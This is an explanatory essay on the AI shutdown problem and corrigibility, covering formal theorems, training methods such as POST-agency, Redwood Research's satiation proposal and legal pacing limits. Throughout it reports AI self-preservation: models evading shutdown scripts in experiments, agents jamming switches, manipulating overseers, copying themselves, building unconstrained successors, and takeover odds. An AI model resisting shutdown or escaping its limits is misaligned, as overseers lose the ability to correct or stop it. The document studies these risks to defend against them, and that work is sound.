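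The scheme also fails the second and third requirements in some cases, because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. In an example from *Corrigibility*, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so by the formula this plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads.

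This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that can shut itself down after every bad outcome has no reason to avoid wild gambles. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this second flaw.

Later work has tried to make the agent value its switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes in its definition that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proves that, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, these agents have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer, and making an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack is an open problem.

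"Shut down" is hard to define for an agent that acts in the world. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### Thornley's three theorems

The results in *Corrigibility* concern agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents. The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it, where the choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the pressed outcome.

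The theorem has six conditions. Most are modest, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better result. The most debatable is that the agent cares only about the consequences of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem, but the second theorem shows why such agents are rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Now suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. Since it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2, it must also prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. It can therefore lack a preference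 in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other 30, it has some reason to care about when it is shut down.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent its own shutdown. A reasonably patient fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it could discover 50 facts today but would be shut down tonight, it will instead spend the day preventing the shutdown, provided that this lets it discover 101 tomorrow. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, but an impatient agent is less useful.

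Developers could try to train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the dislike was general enough, since an agent could also make threats, build a decoy button, mislead people or copy itself to a server without a button. Training against each method might teach the agent to avoid only those methods. The dislike, like the scruples Carlsmith discusses, might also fail to restrain the agent when enough is at stake.

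### Whether real systems meet the conditions

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems give little reason to expect a catastrophe. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game. An AI that cares about people's wishes would also mind defying them, and so wouldn't meet the condition about manipulation. Thorstad grants that such an AI might not do everything people want, but thinks this is far from showing that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

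Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, Krakovna and Kramar can construct others that favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise from experience, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

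These objections refute the claim that any capable AI will resist shutdown. They are less reassuring about when people most need an off switch, which is after the attempt to make the AI care about their wishes has failed, because they then can't rely on the AI to stop out of respect for those wishes.

Experiments so far have had low stakes. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over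 all others.

A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models no longer resisted. They also didn't resist when they learned that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system, which should have made them resist more if they had wanted to survive. The models seem to have resisted earlier because they were trying to finish their assigned task.

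That explanation is only partly reassuring, because the theoretical argument never depended on a wish to survive. A robot that jams its off switch so it can finish painting is also just trying to complete its task. It is more reassuring that clear instructions worked. But the three models that resisted most all date from 2025, and none had much to lose by stopping.

### Agents without a preference about when they stop

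Thornley's second theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn if the law firm offers another £100 a year, but if they were exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would decide the matter. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI systems to have such gaps. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The fact-finder would prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of equal length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one.

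Thornley argues that under uncertainty, such an agent would never give anything up to change when it is shut down. It would compare plans by how well they do for each possible run length and ignore how likely each length is. Suppose the fact-finder has an even chance of a short run with 4 facts or a long run with 10 if it leaves its switch alone. By interfering, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90 per cent, but it would find one fact fewer in either case.

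| | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Expected facts | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Interfere | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the switch because it maximises the expected number of facts. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because it maximises the last column instead. It behaves roughly as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die.

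The training method places an agent in the same situation many times and pays it less for a length it has chosen often:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value collected ÷ most it could have collected in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the current round, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. For example, if λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds, a perfect long run in the third earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

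### Tests of the training method

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on simple agents in a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on neural networks, which collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. In grids they had never seen, these agents chose fairly randomly how long to run before shutdown. Depending on the algorithm, they also collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available in the time they chose than ordinarily trained agents did. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

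They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability Qwen gave the longer option fell from 99.5 per cent before training to 48.7 per cent afterwards. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the project, adds a harder test, in which a model could raise its chance of a longer run by accepting a lower score for every length. The training had not included such gambles.

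| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice, as the theory predicts. But a 30 per cent chance of interfering with shutdown is much too high for a safeguard. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. In an earlier version of the test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to let it run longer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. In all of these tests the models picked from a list of described options, which is very different from operating a real system with a shutdown switch.

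Thorstad objects that the method reduces performance too much. If a short run offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50, and the loss grows with the gap between the two. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, because it compares an agent only with what it could have achieved in a run of the length it chose. Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, since people would usually decide how long they run, but nobody has tested this claim yet.

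### Corrigibility as the only goal

Indifference and incomplete preferences both leave the agent's main goal unchanged and remove its interest in the switch. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, instead proposes making corrigibility the main goal. In *0. CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target", he advises against training for it as one desirable property among many. If an AI also wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to stay on and keep its goals intact, and if it is capable enough, it may act on that reason rather than accept correction.

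*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large general-purpose models. The model's overriding objective would be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It would paint a car pink because its owner asked, with no preference of its own for pink cars. It would also have a reason to repair a broken shutdown switch, since the fault reduces its owner's control.

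Harms regards obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be modified as products of one fairly simple idea, corrigibility. A simple target takes less information to specify than human values do, and an AI might learn it well enough with existing methods, at least in familiar settings. Yudkowsky, however, thinks corrigibility is one of the concepts a machine is least likely to share with people.

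Harms has since found serious flaws in his own proposal, partly through conversations with Wentworth and the researcher Jeremy Gillen. One flaw is in a formula he had offered as a measure of corrigibility. An AI optimising this formula could ruin the universe if people act in line with their values, as one would expect in normal use. The formula is only one attempt to express the idea, but it is a clear example of a definition of human control that looks reasonable and fails badly when optimised.

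Evidence from training would help, but when Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice. Harms thinks people should stop the race to superintelligence, and offers his plan as a risky way to improve the odds if they don't.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its ordinary task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can earn at most 1 point and the smallest act of disobedience lowers the deference score by 0.01, any weight above 100 on deference makes disobedience lose more points than the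 task can earn.

This gives the agent a reason to maintain its switch, which utility indifference does not. Nayebi proves that the agent defers in a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. A further theorem covers decisions over many steps and agents that create other agents. It puts an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent makes small errors in learning each score and in planning.

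The guarantee assumes that someone can supply the five scores with only small errors. Scoring "keeping the switch accessible" requires recognising decoy buttons, threats and misleading arguments. Thornley raised the same difficulty about training a dislike of manipulation. The errors can also be small on average but enormous in rare cases, as with a quantilizer's score.

Strict ranking also has a drawback. If each extra check makes the switch very slightly more reliable, an agent that always puts the switch first may keep checking and never start painting. In 2015, Soares and colleagues warned of this problem for any agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else. The designer therefore has to specify when the switch is reliable enough.

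Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can alter the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure is possible if it only has to check the agent's behaviour over a fixed, finite period.

### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

Christiano and Harms have both hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. It would point out its own flaws and accept repairs, so each version would be closer to full corrigibility than the last. Researchers call the range of starting points from which this would work a basin of attraction. If the basin is wide, developers only need to make the first version corrigible enough to fall within it.

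Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that corrigibility is unnatural for a system that reasons about how to bring about outcomes. Almost any outcome is easier to achieve if the system stays on, so a system that plans well will keep finding reasons to resist shutdown. Harms accepts that these pressures work against corrigibility, but thinks an AI can avoid them if its only final goal is incompatible with taking control.

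His later criticism weakens the picture of the bowl. "Close to corrigible" can mean that an AI behaves almost correctly or that a small change to its design would make it behave correctly, and one can be true without the other. Suppose neural networks can come very close to corrigibility but never reach it. Their behaviour would place them in the bowl, but small repairs would never get them to the bottom, which would require a different architecture. One reader replied that the picture exaggerates a real advantage, and that a weaker tendency towards self-correction would still be valuable.

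A robot's tendency to accept repairs lets people fix flaws elsewhere in the system, but they can't rely on it to let them fix a flaw in that tendency itself. If the robot is corrigible but misjudges colours, it will let its owner recalibrate it. If it has a wrong idea of who its owner is, it may sincerely help the wrong person and treat the real owner's correction as tampering.

Yudkowsky's argument also has limits. Thornley's theorems establish a conflict only for agents with complete preferences over how things turn out, not for every system that can plan. An AI whose motives concern its present action has less reason to stay on. The evidence doesn't settle which kind of system training produces. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms calls corrigibility the most plausible way to reach superintelligence without losing control, while Gillen doubts that aiming for it would make a superintelligent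 AI behave better on an early enough attempt. Both consider superintelligent AI an imminent threat to human survival.

### A willing system and a working switch

All of these proposals concern whether the system would accept being stopped. People also need the means to stop it whether or not it accepts, such as control over its computers, network access and power supply.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, describes how models should be disposed to behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training still has to give models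 this disposition, which is harder than writing the rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes an external way to stop a model. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, regardless of the model's goals. In that time, 1,000 copies of a model working at once can still do nearly ten hours of combined work. Someone also has to notice the problem and give the order, and the system can't halt a copy running on somebody else's computers.

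Preventing such copies is a matter of security. In August 2026 OpenAI listed three kinds of safeguard, one of which was limiting what its systems can access or affect. It had paused some research runs of its frontier models, including those that could execute code, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It said the stricter security had brought great cost and delays to its research.

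A model that is willing to stop can make up for a broken halt system, and a halt system that the model can't reach can make up for an unwilling model. Having both adds protection only as long as they can fail separately. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, whether the halt system works will increasingly depend on the dispositions of the models that guard it.

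## Whether a limit survives reflection, successors and competition

A capable enough system could change its own design or build another system with a different one, and either step could remove a limit its makers imposed. The makers also have a reason to remove the limit themselves, since most limits reduce performance.

### Keeping a goal without keeping a limit

Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI that judges changes to itself by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal. But many limits aren't part of the goal, so this reason doesn't cover them. For example, a robot whose goal is to get a pink car loses nothing, judged by that goal, if it drops the rule that stops it from searching for the very best way to get one.

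Arbital calls a design reflectively consistent if an agent with that design would approve of keeping it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. If it needs a 0.95 chance of a pink car, it would accept either remaining a satisficer or becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would reach 0.95 too.

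Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues for this as follows:

1. The satisficer has some plan that reaches its threshold.
2. It could instead build a maximiser with the same utility function and give it the job.
3. The maximiser can follow the same plan, and will depart from it only for something with a higher expected utility. The expected utility is therefore at least as high as before, unless others penalise the agent for being a maximiser.
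4. Building the maximiser therefore also reaches the threshold, and the satisficer has no reason to rule it out.
5. If the original plan is complicated and building a maximiser is simple, the second is the easier way to finish.

The title claims more than these steps prove, because at step 4 the satisficer is only indifferent. One reader gave an example in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect an average of 9, which meets it. Other readers pointed out that she could meet her threshold without becoming a maximiser by choosing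 her whole strategy in advance, but she would then act just as a maximiser would.

An upper bound on expected utility may not stop an agent from building a maximiser. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers agents that must keep their expected utility within a range. An agent that had to keep the chance of a pink car between 0.90 and 0.95 could not just hand the job to a maximiser, which would push the chance above 0.95. But it could build the maximiser with a probability of 93 per cent and otherwise do nothing, which gives a chance of about 0.93. It would also have a reason not to check the result afterwards, because checking would move its estimate to nearly 0 or nearly 1, outside the range.

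### Why a quantilizer is less open to this

A quantilizer picks its plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. The bound also applies to plans to build a maximiser. If the base distribution reflects what people doing the same job would do, and they would almost never build a maximiser, the quantilizer will seldom build one.

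This protection depends on such plans being rare in the base distribution, and they may not stay rare. A firm with a thousand cars to paint might reasonably hand the job to an AI agent. If one base plan in 200 gives the job to a powerful optimiser, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of them half the time.

A quantilizer might also stop choosing at random. The average of several values can't be higher than the highest, so an agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by choosing randomly among unequal options. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* calls this the standard objection to designs that rely on randomness, and describes an agent to which it doesn't apply. This agent believes its utility function is wrong in ways it can never correct. It knows only that the error is small on average over the base distribution, and it plans for the worst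 error consistent with that.

For example, suppose the base distribution makes 100 actions equally likely, with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the average error is at most 0.005. In the worst case, all of the error falls on one action, and its score is too high by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The table gives the value the agent can count on if it chooses at random among its highest-scoring actions.

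| Actions it chooses among | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The best ten | 0.955 | 0.050 | 0.905 |
| All 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

Choosing among the best ten gives the highest guaranteed value, so the agent acts as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It would refuse to become a maximiser, because it calculates that the change would lower the guaranteed value from 0.905 to 0.5. Designers who set q by the reliability of the score do the same arithmetic, but here the agent shares their doubts about the score. The essay also proves that such an agent can't do better by its original standard if it rewrites itself to pursue something else, provided it revises its set of possible utility functions in a particular way as it learns.

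These assumptions are demanding. If the agent could learn its true utility function, it would lose its reason to choose at random, much as the agent in the problem of fully updated deference loses its reason to defer. Someone also has to justify the bound on the average error, which one reader thought was most of the difficulty. Given the bound, an ordinary quantilizer that picks one whole plan at the start is already safe, because any plan that builds a disastrous optimiser must be very rare in the base distribution. The reader thought a tight bound would be hard to get, because simple ways of assigning probabilities to plans don't clearly separate those that build optimisers from the rest.

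Arbital suggests that the optimisation done by anything an agent builds should count against the agent's own allowance. The agent could then build a successor as mild as itself but not a stronger one. This requires a measure of optimisation that covers a wide range of things, since even a thermostat steers a room towards one temperature. Arbital treats reflective stability as the key unsolved part of mild optimisation.

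### The case that laziness won't last

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument about satisficers to any AI that would rather not try hard. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they imagine a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. A person who hates work has an excellent reason to do so, and even one who just does what the job needs and then stops may find creating the servant as easy as doing the job.

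They also suspect that people who seem lazy often just lack easy opportunities. A person with no great ambitions might still ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria. A more intelligent system can achieve more with the same effort, so a fixed amount of laziness restrains it less. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same material, applies their point about open-ended drives here, comparing the AI to a person who has enough oxygen but still wants other things.

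Yudkowsky and Soares call such analogies simplifications of a deeper reason. They think a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes it only a little, not too hard, and builds nothing that pushes harder. Developers could penalise an AI in training for doing more than a task required, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce only a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI became more capable, reflected and modified itself.

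### What supports the simplicity claim

Their evidence is what they call a recurring lesson of the research so far, and the record fits the claim. Satisficers, utility indifference and the stepwise version of impact penalties all leave an agent free to build something that ignores the limit. But these are failures of rules that people wrote down, and training doesn't start from written rules. How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it, as with proxies. A quantilizer's rule is very short once the base distribution is available. For a language model, an earlier version of the model can supply that distribution, though with the weaknesses that Cohen and colleagues found.

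In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out and then disputes another argument for expecting maximisers, that highly capable systems will probably maximise expected utility because others could exploit them if they didn't. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle how aggressively they will pursue their goals. An agent could maximise a utility function that places a high value on its own restraint, and nobody could exploit it for doing so. The difficulty would be giving a machine that utility function.

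Trained systems provide some evidence too. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also from the book's online material, says that some AIs have acted a bit lazy and that AI companies retrained them to push harder. So training can produce a system that doesn't push hard, at least at those systems' level of ability. The retraining is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the industry. But because developers removed the laziness, rather than the systems reasoning their way out of it, it doesn't test their claim about what happens when a lazy system reflects on itself.

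The hard-working servant is also less dangerous when the lazy system has only intermediate ability, because any agent it starts will usually be a model that people have already built and tested. That agent may escape the first system's limits, but it adds no ability that developers don't already have to guard against. The argument about the servant applies fully only once a system can build something more capable than its developers' best model.

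Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligence and AIs that developers have pushed far enough to cure cancer. They also doubt that anyone can reliably train any disposition into an AI, which would make laziness no worse a training target than any other disposition. Their argument is a good reason not to rely entirely on a lazy superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that a limit on a less capable system will fail.

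### Limits that only have to last for a while

Some researchers therefore want limits to hold only until systems of intermediate ability have helped people work out how to control stronger ones. Carlsmith hopes for the same from motives that tolerate some error. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that, during this period, developers satisfy wants they never intended an AI to have but could easily meet. Training may leave an AI with such a want, for example a wish for a high score. If cheating is the best way for the AI to get that score, the developers have needlessly made it their opponent.

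The developers could instead give the AI the high score whatever the quality of its work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for doing the task well. Even an AI that wants training to reinforce its behaviour might be easy to satisfy, because the developers could update a copy of its weights and never use the copy.

To find the right payment, the developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks. It could have the payment for certain, or it could have a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. If all its unintended wants are cheap, it should then cooperate unless:

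chance that a takeover succeeds > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise

An AI that fully trusts its developers to pay it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to rebel. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will pay, a 79 per cent chance of success is enough, and if it thinks payment is as likely as not, it needs only about 50 per cent. Preventing rebellion this way therefore depends heavily on the AI believing that the developers are honest, and it has reason to be suspicious, since they can control what it sees and believes.

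According to the essay, the procedure could also fail if the AI is very confident of winning, rightly or wrongly, or if it has wants that aren't easily satisfied. Suppose easily satisfied wants account for 90 per cent of an AI's unintended motivation and a desire for power accounts for the rest. Satisfying those wants leaves the desire for power as the main unintended motive, although the AI would still not want to get caught and lose what it is being given. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In the essay's test of a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences.

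Redwood Research says the method is "not an indefinitely scalable solution". It warns that once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, those with unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are still at high risk of taking control. Redwood agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this, but they differ over whether weaker systems can do enough useful work first.

That work would include research on alignment, which is hard to check. Redwood Research hopes that a satisfied AI would put less effort into impressing its graders and more into solving the problem. It might also give up sooner, as a person with nothing at stake might after ten failed attempts. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that might make it care more about success and less about losing the payment. Redwood Research accepts that there may be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard.

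A limited system also doesn't pass its limits on to the models it helps to build. People decide how to train the next model, and an AI that follows its instructions perfectly may write much of the code for a successor without those limits, even if no AI has tried to escape them.

### Why developers loosen limits

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to avoid lazy AI because it is less profitable. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also in their online material, points out that users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests. Perseverance becomes more difficult to separate from usefulness as tasks get harder, because an agent that stops at the first obstacle can't finish a job that takes a day.

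Recent products fit this expectation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that solve complex, multi-step problems independently, and reports advocates' concern that companies' systems do more of the work autonomously. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and promoted the last by citing its first place on an index of coding agents.

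Customers don't want unlimited persistence, though. An agent that deletes the wrong files while doing a task costs its owner money, so the market rewards limits that prevent harm customers notice. It rewards limits against rare disasters much less, because those disasters would mostly harm other people.

Some developers do accept delays for the sake of safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, which he runs, has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that he calls this delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

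Anthropic also keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. This limits how quickly one generation can help build the next, regardless of the model's dispositions.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", but thinks a leading company can counteract it by showing that careful practices attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that a careful leading company also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Both effects can occur at once, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Neither effect does much to protect a company that keeps a limit its rivals abandon, if that limit makes it less competitive.

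### Limits set by law

A law can put the same limit on every company in a country, so that none loses ground to domestic rivals by obeying it. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have called for something similar in an open letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development (cited in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

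In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the three, says it sets a minimum standard and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. A discussion draft followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

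The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Together, these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside the companies.

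A legal limit on AI development depends on measurement, though not on how a machine reasons about itself. Goodhart's law applies to companies as well as machines, so if regulators restrict growth in test scores, a company has a reason to build abilities that the tests miss. Computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms can make a model more capable without using more of it. Both measures can therefore miss gains in capability, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the companies.

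Amodei proposes a simpler rule for recursive self-improvement. A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress, but it limits only how often such steps happen, not their size. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects from the other side that the plan does nothing to keep the officials running it trustworthy.

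A national law doesn't bind foreign developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind US AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow US work. A slower US industry would give Chinese companies less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the claim that any US limit would put China ahead, although the estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese companies could achieve alone, which nobody has observed.

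As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. AP expects the Democrats who will control Congress in 2027 to have difficulty passing AI rules, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in December 2026. Some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own by the summer of 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues' *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).
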